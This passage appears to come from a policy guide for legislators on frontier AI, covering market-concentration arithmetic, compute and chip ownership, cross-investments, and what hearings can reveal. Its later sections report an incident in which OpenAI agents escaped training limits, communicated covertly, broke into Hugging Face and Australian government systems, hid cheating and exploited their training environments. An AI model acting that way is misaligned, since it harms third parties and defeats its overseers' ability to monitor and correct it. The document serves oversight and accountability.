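| Nvidia | None; mainly a supplier | Doubtful | Yes | Unclear |
| LawZero | Capable AI without goals of its own | No | No | No |

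## Measuring how concentrated the work is

Different organisations in that table dominate the field depending on what one counts. OpenAI built most of the models that have set new records since 2023, yet it owns very little of the hardware it uses. Google has set few records but owns more computing power than any other company. Nvidia hardly competes as a developer, but most American developers depend on its chips. When a witness says that "a handful of companies" control AI, a committee should ask whether the witness means models, compute, money, chips or researchers, because the leading companies are different for each.

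### Two standard measures

Economists usually measure concentration with the four-firm share or the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The four-firm share is the four largest companies' combined share of the market. If they hold 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%, it is 75%. It is also 75% if one company holds 72% and the next three hold 1% each, although buyers would then have far less choice.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) separates those two cases by squaring each company's percentage before adding:

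HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the largest company's percentage share, s₂ is the second largest company's, and so on through all n companies. If many tiny companies share the remaining quarter, the more even market scores about 1,600 and the market with a dominant company scores about 5,200. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, so a market that scores 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal-sized companies.

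Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800. In such a market, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100. They normally calculate the index from sales. Superintelligence has no sales, so anyone calculating an index for it has to count something else, and the result depends largely on what they count.

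### Who has built the best models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, publishes a Capabilities Index that combines a model's results on many standard tests, called benchmarks, into one score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be included. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

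For a worked example, take every model that scored higher than all the models released on earlier days, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the dated table that Epoch AI published in September, with that month's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra added, there are 25. OpenAI built 19 of them, Anthropic 4 and Google 2, which makes their shares 76%, 16% and 8%:

HHI = 76² + 16² + 8² = 5,776 + 256 + 64 = 6,096

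That is more than three times the guidelines' threshold. The four-firm share is uninformative here because only three companies appear and it must be 100%.

The count can easily change because Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in. In an earlier edition of the table, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5 narrowly missed one in June. In the September edition, Fable 5 set a record and Opus 4.6 was less than a tenth of a point below the record at the time. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.6* now ranks the model second at its release. Counting both records, one from each edition, would give Anthropic 5 out of 26 and an index of about 5,770.

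Counting releases also favours a company that releases often. If one developer releases a slightly better model every month and another makes the same progress in one release a year, the first could set twelve records and the second only one. OpenAI has benefited from this. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, but it counts for as much as GPT-4, which led for 352 days. OpenAI also tends to release a standard version and a stronger one together, and both may beat the old record. The table below shows the index under other ways of counting.

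| Unit counted, to 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every record-setting model | 19 | 4 | 2 | about 6,100 |
| Only the best model from each release day | 14 | 4 | 2 | 5,400 |
| Days in the lead since GPT-4's release | 1,020 | 210 | 39 | about 6,740 |
| Days in the lead since 29 February 2024 | 668 | 210 | 39 | about 5,850 |

The number of days a company spends in the lead doesn't depend on how often it releases models. OpenAI's share nevertheless rises from 76% to 80%, because GPT-4 led for almost a year with no serious competition. The last row starts on the day Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4.

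Every row is far above 1,800, but no row gives any credit for a close second place. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June by 0.8 points, when the 90% confidence interval for each of the two models was about six points wide. Among models released by the beginning of August 2026, eight developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and SpaceXAI) had one within nine points of the best, which is less than eight months of progress at the recent rate. If a committee treated those eight as equals, the index would be 1,250, below the threshold. A witness could therefore use the same table to claim either that one company dominates or that eight are competing.

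Models also now hold the lead only briefly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times after February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. That count overstates the rivalry between companies because it includes OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models. The leading company changed nine times from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-6 Astra. Other indexes have different leaders. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic overtook Google in November 2026 on the index published by the firm Artificial Analysis, when Claude Fable 5.2 outscored Gemini 4 Carbon. Google looks like a much stronger competitor there than on Epoch's index, which it led for 39 days.

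### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its paper *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google first, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022.

Those two figures set limits on the index. If Google is the largest owner, none of the other four can have more than 25%. The squares of the five shares must add up to between about 1,150 and 1,700. The low end assumes the other four are equal, and the high end assumes two of them are as large as possible. If the rest is split among small owners, it would add little. Ownership of compute is therefore probably a little below the guidelines' threshold, and much less concentrated than the record-setting models.

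Ownership doesn't show who uses the chips to train models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's use in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and counts each newer chip as several H100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Among these five, the four-firm share is 90% and the index is about 2,200. Five equal companies would score 2,000, so the developers are fairly evenly matched on compute. But the estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind could have used anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

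The 2,200 figure is also based on treating the five as the whole market. Epoch AI says that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading frontier developers. Much of it runs other companies' products and research. If the five use less than half of the world total, their shares are less than half as large and the squares of those shares less than a quarter as large, so together they contribute under 560 points. A company that wanted to look small could use the world total, and a critic could count only the five, without either making an arithmetic error.

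Older data show how companies came to dominate the largest AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the private sector's share of the computing power in a sample of large clusters rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About 75% of the sample's computing power was in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five to one. More recently, Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the American advantage at around ten to one. The advantage may not have doubled, since Pilz and colleagues could count only the clusters they could find, and Chinese companies disclose little. Epoch AI's ownership data are also less detailed on China. They name the main American owners but treat Chinese customers as one group, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

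### Capital spending and chips

The companies that own most of the compute are also buying most of the new machines. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that hyperscalers' capital spending will be $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch had predicted. Alphabet's expected $205 billion would be roughly a quarter of the year's total. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion equals about a day and a half of hyperscaler spending at the projected 2026 rate.

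Chip supply is more concentrated than either. Google gets around three quarters of its compute from chips of its own design, but the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. Nvidia also relies on them. It has disclosed that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue, a figure Epoch AI uses to estimate who owns the chips. Other buyers, including start-ups and universities, have to compete for the remaining chips.

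Further up the supply chain, buyers have hardly any choice. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuits, so an index for those machines would be 10,000. This concentration is one reason governments that want to slow a developer find it easier to restrict hardware than research. It is also one reason a dispute over export licences can matter more to a Chinese developer than any law on AI.

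### Researchers and universities

No public data show what share of the best AI researchers each developer employs. The companies keep team sizes confidential and use different job titles, and one exceptional engineer may matter more than a hundred ordinary ones. Data by country are better. The *Global AI Talent Tracker* (2024), by the think tank MacroPolo, found that among researchers with papers accepted at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Those figures are old, and conference papers are a weaker guide to frontier work now that the companies publish less of it.

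The pay on offer suggests that developers believe few people can do the work. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had a reason to make a rival look desperate, so a committee shouldn't repeat the number as fact. But Meta did rebuild its laboratory that summer by hiring from competitors, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought good researchers were plentiful.

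Universities still train most of these people and publish much of the most cited research, but they no longer build the leading models. According to Stanford University's *AI Index* (2025), nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 came from industry, up from 60% the year before. That count includes models that are influential or technically interesting but not at the frontier. At the frontier, none of the 25 record-setting models came from a university. A committee that calls a professor should therefore expect independent judgement about frontier models rather than experience of training one.

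### What keeps the number of frontier developers small

Money is the most obvious barrier for newcomers, and the cost of one training run understates it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development. Epoch had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A newcomer would have to pay for failed experiments before it had a model worth selling.

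Spending on compute has also grown too fast for most companies to match. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

A developer with money may still not get chips, because suppliers commit much of their output in advance to the largest buyers. Frontier developers have been able to grow their compute faster than the world's total because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI expects that they may take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how quickly the world can produce chips. One developer could then expand quickly only by outbidding another. That would probably reduce the number of serious competitors, but it would also slow them all down.

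A developer can use its best model internally before anyone outside can buy it, so its researchers work with better tools than a rival's do. If automated AI research then led to recursive self-improvement, the gap between the leader and its rivals could become permanent.

So far, the scores do not fit that account well. A leader with compounding gains should hold the top place for longer and longer, but the median stay has been about seven weeks. The best score has also risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, whereas compounding gains would have made it curve upwards. This is fairly good evidence that no developer had pulled far ahead by the summer of 2026. But the scores cover only released models, and a developer pulling ahead in private might prefer not to release its best one.

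### What helps other developers to catch up

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and alter, let others start close to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag may be longer. Epoch has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so their scores overstate their abilities. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Qwen4-Max, released on 16 November, as closed. If the strongest Chinese developers all did the same, an outside group could fall a year behind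 even if it were as skilled as before.

The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record score of 144.6 in March 2025. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0. Going by its name, it has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at each step, which makes it small enough to run on one powerful computer. Prices at the frontier are falling too. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends to Claude Fable 5.2, down from $10 for Fable 5.1.

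When existing AI capabilities become cheaper, more people can use them, but concentration at the frontier falls little. The leading companies use the same efficiencies and spend the savings on larger experiments. A legislator worried about criminals misusing AI should care most about how soon an old capability becomes cheap, while one worried about superintelligence needs to know how many companies can pay for the next record-setting model.

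Staff who leave a lab take knowledge with them that no patent or contract can fully protect. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab released its Inkling models in July 2026, and the better of them scored 150.2 on Epoch AI's table, level with GPT-5, which was released eleven months earlier. That score is impressive for such a young company, but it was 12 points below the best model, a wider gap than the average for open-weight developers. Departing staff can't take computing power with them, so founders who want to close the remaining gap of about a year generally need a large backer, and the most likely backers already own, supply or invest in a competitor.

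### Investments and cloud contracts between rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their competitors for compute. Both rent nearly all of it from cloud providers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also build their own models. Anthropic also rents from SpaceX, which makes Grok. Google rents capacity from SpaceX too, even though it has more compute than any other company in the world.

The shareholdings run in similar directions:

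- Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Amazon invested in Anthropic first, and agreed in February 2026 to invest in OpenAI too.
- Google has invested in Anthropic and, in 2015, put money into SpaceX.
- Nvidia has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all of which use its chips.

An ordinary index leaves out these ties because it treats every company as a separate competitor. In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed adding β × s₁ × s₂ to the index when one company owns a fraction β of a rival but doesn't control it. Here s₁ and s₂ are the two companies' percentage shares. The reasoning is that a company that takes a customer from a rival it partly owns loses part of the gain through its investment, so it competes a little less hard.

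Court filings in early 2025 showed that Google held about 14% of Anthropic. Among the five large American users of compute, Google DeepMind had a 25.8% share at the end of that year and Anthropic had 19.4%. The correction for Google's stake is 0.14 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 70 points on an index of 2,200. A full merger would add 2 × 25.8 × 19.4, or about 1,000 points, which is ten times the increase at which the agencies presume harm. On that measure the investment matters, but far less than a merger would.

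The cloud contracts probably matter more than the shares. A supplier knows how much capacity its customer has ordered and when it wants it, which helps the supplier predict when the next large training run will start. It can also offer better terms to one developer than to another, or keep scarce chips for its own laboratory. But the supplier depends on its customer too, because a cloud company that has built data centres for one large customer would struggle to fill them if that customer left. Epoch AI notes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both want some compute of their own, with Anthropic planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Anthropic would then rely less on renting capacity from Google, but would still need its chips.

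These arrangements also make it hard to say how much compute a developer has. Cloud companies sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers and run them on their own machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales as its own, pays for the computing and also gives the partner a share. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. The choice of method can change an estimate of a developer's compute by around 10% to 25%. The developer also may not be able to move these machines to research. When a committee asks an executive how much compute the company uses, it should specify whether to include what partners use to sell the company's models, and ask how much the company could switch to training.

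### How much of the frontier a few witnesses would cover

Witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would represent the companies behind all 25 record-setting models and about 74% of the compute that the five large American developers used at the end of 2025. Adding Meta and SpaceXAI would cover all five. A sixth American developer would add little to what a committee knows about the frontier. A cloud or chip company would add more, because it could supply figures to compare with what its customers have told the committee. The small number of developers also matters to the dispute over giving them an antitrust exemption to agree on a slower pace. A pact among three companies is easier to reach and check than one among thirty, but it is also more dangerous to their competitors.

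All of those witnesses would be American, but some of the leading developers are Chinese. Among models released by the beginning of August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4, both higher than any model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. A committee that called only the five American companies that summer would have missed two of the top four developers by that measure. Google has since released its Gemini 4 models, so the order may have changed.

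The omission matters most when an executive argues that American developers can't slow down because of China. In July, Kimi K3 reached a level that OpenAI had passed a little over four months earlier, in March. Transformer puts the American lead at about seven months and attributes it to the advantage in compute. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up much of a four-month lead, but less than half of a seven-month one. An executive who makes this argument ought to be able to tell the committee which estimate the company uses for planning and how the company arrived at it.

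## Deciding what a hearing can reveal that other sources cannot

A committee may get only a few hours with a developer's executives, and it shouldn't spend them on facts its staff could find in a published document, such as a model's score on a public benchmark. A better subject is how far behind a company assumes China is when it makes plans, because only the company knows that. Before it sends invitations, a committee should work out what developers learn before anyone else and how much of that comes out in other ways.

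### What developers learn first

Developers know far more than anyone else about models they have not released. An unreleased model carried out most of the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing it as an internal research model that only a small number of its staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Outsiders had never seen the model, so they could not warn that it combined these traits.

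They also know how their own staff use AI. A company may give a model more freedom on its internal network than any customer would allow, and it may switch off safeguards to see what the model can do, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the break-in. Companies know how they divide their computing among products, research and safety work, which outsiders can only estimate.

A hearing can also reveal incidents that companies haven't made public. According to Fladgate, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by early October. Most of the cases outsiders haven't heard about may be trivial, but only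 the companies can confirm that, and even they have to search for them. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to have its AI models search about 50 petabytes of records, so what it knows about its own agents depends on which records it decides to search.

Developers decide when to start the next large training run, how much compute to give it and which behaviour to reward. Probably few people outside Anthropic knew that it planned to start pretraining a model in November until Amodei announced a delay to January. For safety, the rewards may matter more than the date. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment when the proper tools failed. Someone who tested only the finished model might have noticed this behaviour but could not have traced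 it to the training rewards.

Outsiders probably know least about how much of the developers' research AI now does. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, read parts of a letter from AISI aloud to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other select committees. AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, that the practice was accelerating, and that how far it would go was "highly uncertain", according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. If AISI, which tests these companies' models, is unsure, a committee is unlikely to settle the matter by reading published papers. Burnham had received the letter only the weekend before, so questioning the government can also give legislators new information about developers.

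### Sources that don't require a hearing

The easiest source to consult is the system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that the developer normally publishes when it releases the model. Some system cards run to hundreds of pages and include unflattering results. But a model that stays inside the company may never have one, and the developer chooses which tests to describe.

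Outside testers can check some of a developer's claims, but only on terms the developer accepts. Like AISI's testing, the US government's review of models before release is voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request. Two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information.

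METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that, except as noted in its report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR depends on good relations with developers. It stood by its findings but disclosed that fear of discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. A committee needs a developer's goodwill less, so it is better placed to ask about the matters that OpenAI excluded.

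Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Most covered incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That category might have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though lawyers could argue about it. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts the incident reports and summaries from public records requests, so legislators elsewhere won't normally see them.

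Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a company places a model on the market, and that OpenAI never did so with the model mainly responsible for the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, also took part, so the duty may have covered part of the incident. On 4 September, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the UK's AI minister to ask which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

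Regulators and courts can demand documents that a company would never volunteer. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, opened an inquiry into AI developers in 2026. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states had already told the company to preserve its records. A legal group sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the break-in. These proceedings may eventually produce better evidence than any hearing. But they can take years, and because they concern breaches of existing law, the lawyers involved have little reason to ask when a company expects to automate its research.

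### What is left to ask

| What developers know first | What a committee can often get elsewhere | What is left for a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | System cards for released models, and AISI or METR findings if the developer agreed to tests | How capable the best internal model is, and who outside the company has tested it |
| Internal use | Published safety frameworks | What models may do on the company's network, and who can stop them |
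| Incidents | Published reports, and accounts by victims | Near misses, who knew about them, and why work continued |
| Training plans | Announcements and share prospectuses | What would make the company delay or cancel its next large run |
| AI's part in research | Companies' own statements and AISI's general assessment | Which decisions people still make |

Much of the last column concerns decisions and the reasons for them, which companies rarely publish. Two senators wrote separately to OpenAI about the break-in on 10 September. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes a spokesman's reply that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. If an executive gave that answer at a hearing, legislators would ask a follow-up question.

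A hearing is much less useful for finding out why a model misbehaved. METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Members can't do this in five-minute turns, but they can ask whether anyone has done such an investigation and what the company excluded from it.

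### The Hugging Face break-in, from May to September 2026

The break-in took months to come out in full, and most of what the public knows about it came from the companies and from METR. OpenAI gave its own chronology in a technical report on 26 August. With the later events added, the main dates are:

- 26 May: OpenAI's agents reach the internet through a flaw during training. Around the same time, an internal team notices agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission.
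- 27 June: A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that nobody needs to stop the test.
- 5 July: Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software store, and shut it down.
- 7 July: Cybersecurity tests resume.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible.
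- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.
- 26 August: OpenAI and METR publish their reports.
- 30 September: A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on the break-in.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the intrusion the same day it worked out what had happened. The ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, are counted from the intrusion itself, so they mostly reflect how long OpenAI took to notice. The delay in information reaching OpenAI's own leaders was more troubling. In late May, a team saw agents reaching the internet, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating. An executive testifying in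 June could therefore have honestly said that he knew of no such problem.

Hugging Face's account helped outsiders judge OpenAI's. On 29 July it published a detailed technical report, while OpenAI offered a short update (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's report in August was much fuller, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it left out the exact instructions researchers gave the agents and contained less direct evidence than Hugging Face's. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI's account of the warnings in May therefore rests on its own investigation, with help from advisers it engaged, such as the security firm CrowdStrike.

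After the break-in, Altman spoke to legislators in closed-door meetings on Capitol Hill, according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. The public does have his answer to a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had hacked other systems: "I mean there could be, yeah." Within about two months, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had got into Australian and American government websites.

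Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee, wrote to Altman in September with 16 questions and a request for documents. He complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman then declined to attend the hearing (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, explained how the agents had cooperated and tried to hide their cheating, but METR had published most of that five weeks earlier. He could not say why on-call staff had let the test continue in June, because OpenAI had excluded its own investigation from METR's work.

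At the session, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He explained that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people did not fully understand. Specialists already knew this, but Gallego's simple question got it into the record in words that other legislators could use.

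### The Medicare breach and the Sydney hearing

A hearing added more in the Australian case. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating got into non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face break-in. It emailed the government at a publicly listed address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That was 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after OpenAI learned of it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 23 September. OpenAI says the model reached no personal health records.

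By chance, Parliament already had a committee that could take up the matter. Both houses had agreed on 20 August to set up a joint select committee on AI (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). On 6 October the committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney, after Altman had declined to appear.

By then the public knew about the breach, so the hearing was useful mainly for explaining the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as admitting that "it's not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The first answer suggests setting a deadline,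 and the second suggests naming a government contact.

Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age. This was probably the most important thing he said, because if a government can't detect such breaches itself, it learns only about those that companies look for and report. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, had voiced the same suspicion in Washington a week earlier, but Kwon's admission gave legislators an actual case.

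Kwon gave one new figure, saying that OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its compute for work on improving model alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. The figure is vague, and without the earlier percentage nobody can tell how large the increase was. A member could have asked what the share was in January and what OpenAI counted as alignment work. Kwon also said that live monitoring of models during training had enabled OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The state government can check that claim against its own records.

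Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This was useful evidence because companies don't often publish such findings about a particular country. The review could have missed a breach, but if one comes to light, the committee can ask Orr why.

Press accounts of the session mention only public evidence. The apology and the reasons for the delay did not need a closed session, and giving them in private would have done little for Australians who wanted an explanation.

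### When an interested witness is worth hearing

Kwon and Orr both had reasons to make their companies look responsible. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a witness. In their theory, an expert knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, the two want somewhat different outcomes, and the expert faces no direct penalty for lying. The decision-maker can't check what the expert says but knows how far their interests differ.

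Suppose the risk from a developer's work is a number r between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The developer knows r. The legislature wants rules whose strictness equals r, and the developer wants them 0.1 less strict. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual strictness and the strictness it wants.

The company can't credibly announce an exact figure. If legislators believed exact figures, a company whose risk was 0.6 would claim 0.5 to get the rules it wanted. Legislators who expected this would add 0.1 to every figure, so the company would claim 0.4, and the understatement would grow until legislators could learn nothing from an exact figure.

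It can credibly say whether the risk is "low" or "high", however, provided the line between the two is in the right place. Call that dividing point a. On hearing "low", the legislature knows that the risk is somewhere between 0 and a, and it chooses the midpoint, a/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (1 + a)/2. A company whose risk is exactly a must like both responses equally, or companies just to one side of the line would lie. Its preferred strictness, a − 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the two responses:

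a − 0.1 = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = 0.25 + a/2

This gives a = 0.7, so the legislature sets strictness at 0.35 if the company reports "low" risk and at 0.85 if it reports "high" risk. A company whose risk is 0.75 would like a strictness of 0.65. It truthfully reports "high" because it would rather have rules that are 0.2 too strict for it than rules that are 0.3 too lax.

Without any testimony, the legislature would choose 0.5, and its average squared error would be about 0.083. The two messages cut that error by almost two thirds, to about 0.031. The company also does better on average, because even a company that wants lax rules doesn't want them set blindly. An admission of danger is more informative than a reassurance, because "high" places the risk within a range of 0.3, whereas "low" leaves a range of 0.7.

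The dividing point is a = 0.5 + 2 × gap, so it rises as the gap in interests grows. At a gap of 0.25 it reaches 1, so the company would not say "high" at any level of risk, and the legislature learns nothing. A third message, which would allow finer distinctions, is credible only if the gap is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. These are upper limits on what the legislature can learn, because if legislators ignore everything a witness says, the witness has no reason to be truthful.

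### What makes such testimony more informative

The result changes most when legislators can verify the evidence, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981. Suppose each company can prove its level of risk, and everybody knows this. The safest companies will produce their proof. Legislators will then assume that the silent companies are riskier than average, which gives the safest of those a reason to produce their proof too. This continues until legislators treat silence as an admission of high risk. The argument fails if a company can plausibly say that it never collected the evidence, so a committee should establish that a record exists before asking for it. For example, it could ask OpenAI for the staff notes on the alert of 27 June, because OpenAI has already said that staff investigated the alert.

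Penalties for lying, which vary with a committee's powers, can also make an exact figure credible. If legislators took the company's figure at face value, telling the truth would leave the company with rules 0.1 stricter than it wanted, a loss of 0.1², or 0.01. An expected penalty above 0.01 would make honesty the better choice. If the chance of being caught is only one in ten, the penalty itself must be more than 0.1. If the rules would be 0.3 stricter than the company wanted, the expected penalty would have to be nine times as large. Penalties do little to make forecasts and opinions credible, because a prosecutor can hardly ever prove that they are lies.

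A second witness may help, depending on what that witness wants. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, studies a decision-maker who hears two fully informed experts in turn. In their model, a second expert adds nothing of value when both lean the same way, but always helps when they lean in opposite directions. If the opposed experts can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn everything they know. Two executives who both want lighter rules are therefore a poor pair of witnesses on regulation, even if their companies compete fiercely.

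Hugging Face had its own records of the July break-in and good reason to publish details that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has called for a law requiring companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents then did. He would have been a better witness to pair with an OpenAI executive than the chief executive of another developer.

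### How well the theory fits real hearings

Witnesses tend to fall back on statements that would be true at almost any level of risk. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, put four developers' representatives under oath. She asked them to promise not to release a model that failed either an internal test or a test run by outsiders the company hadn't chosen. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). That leaves the decision with OpenAI. When asked about putting numbers on the risks, Meta's Shane Cahill said he did not want to be imprecise.

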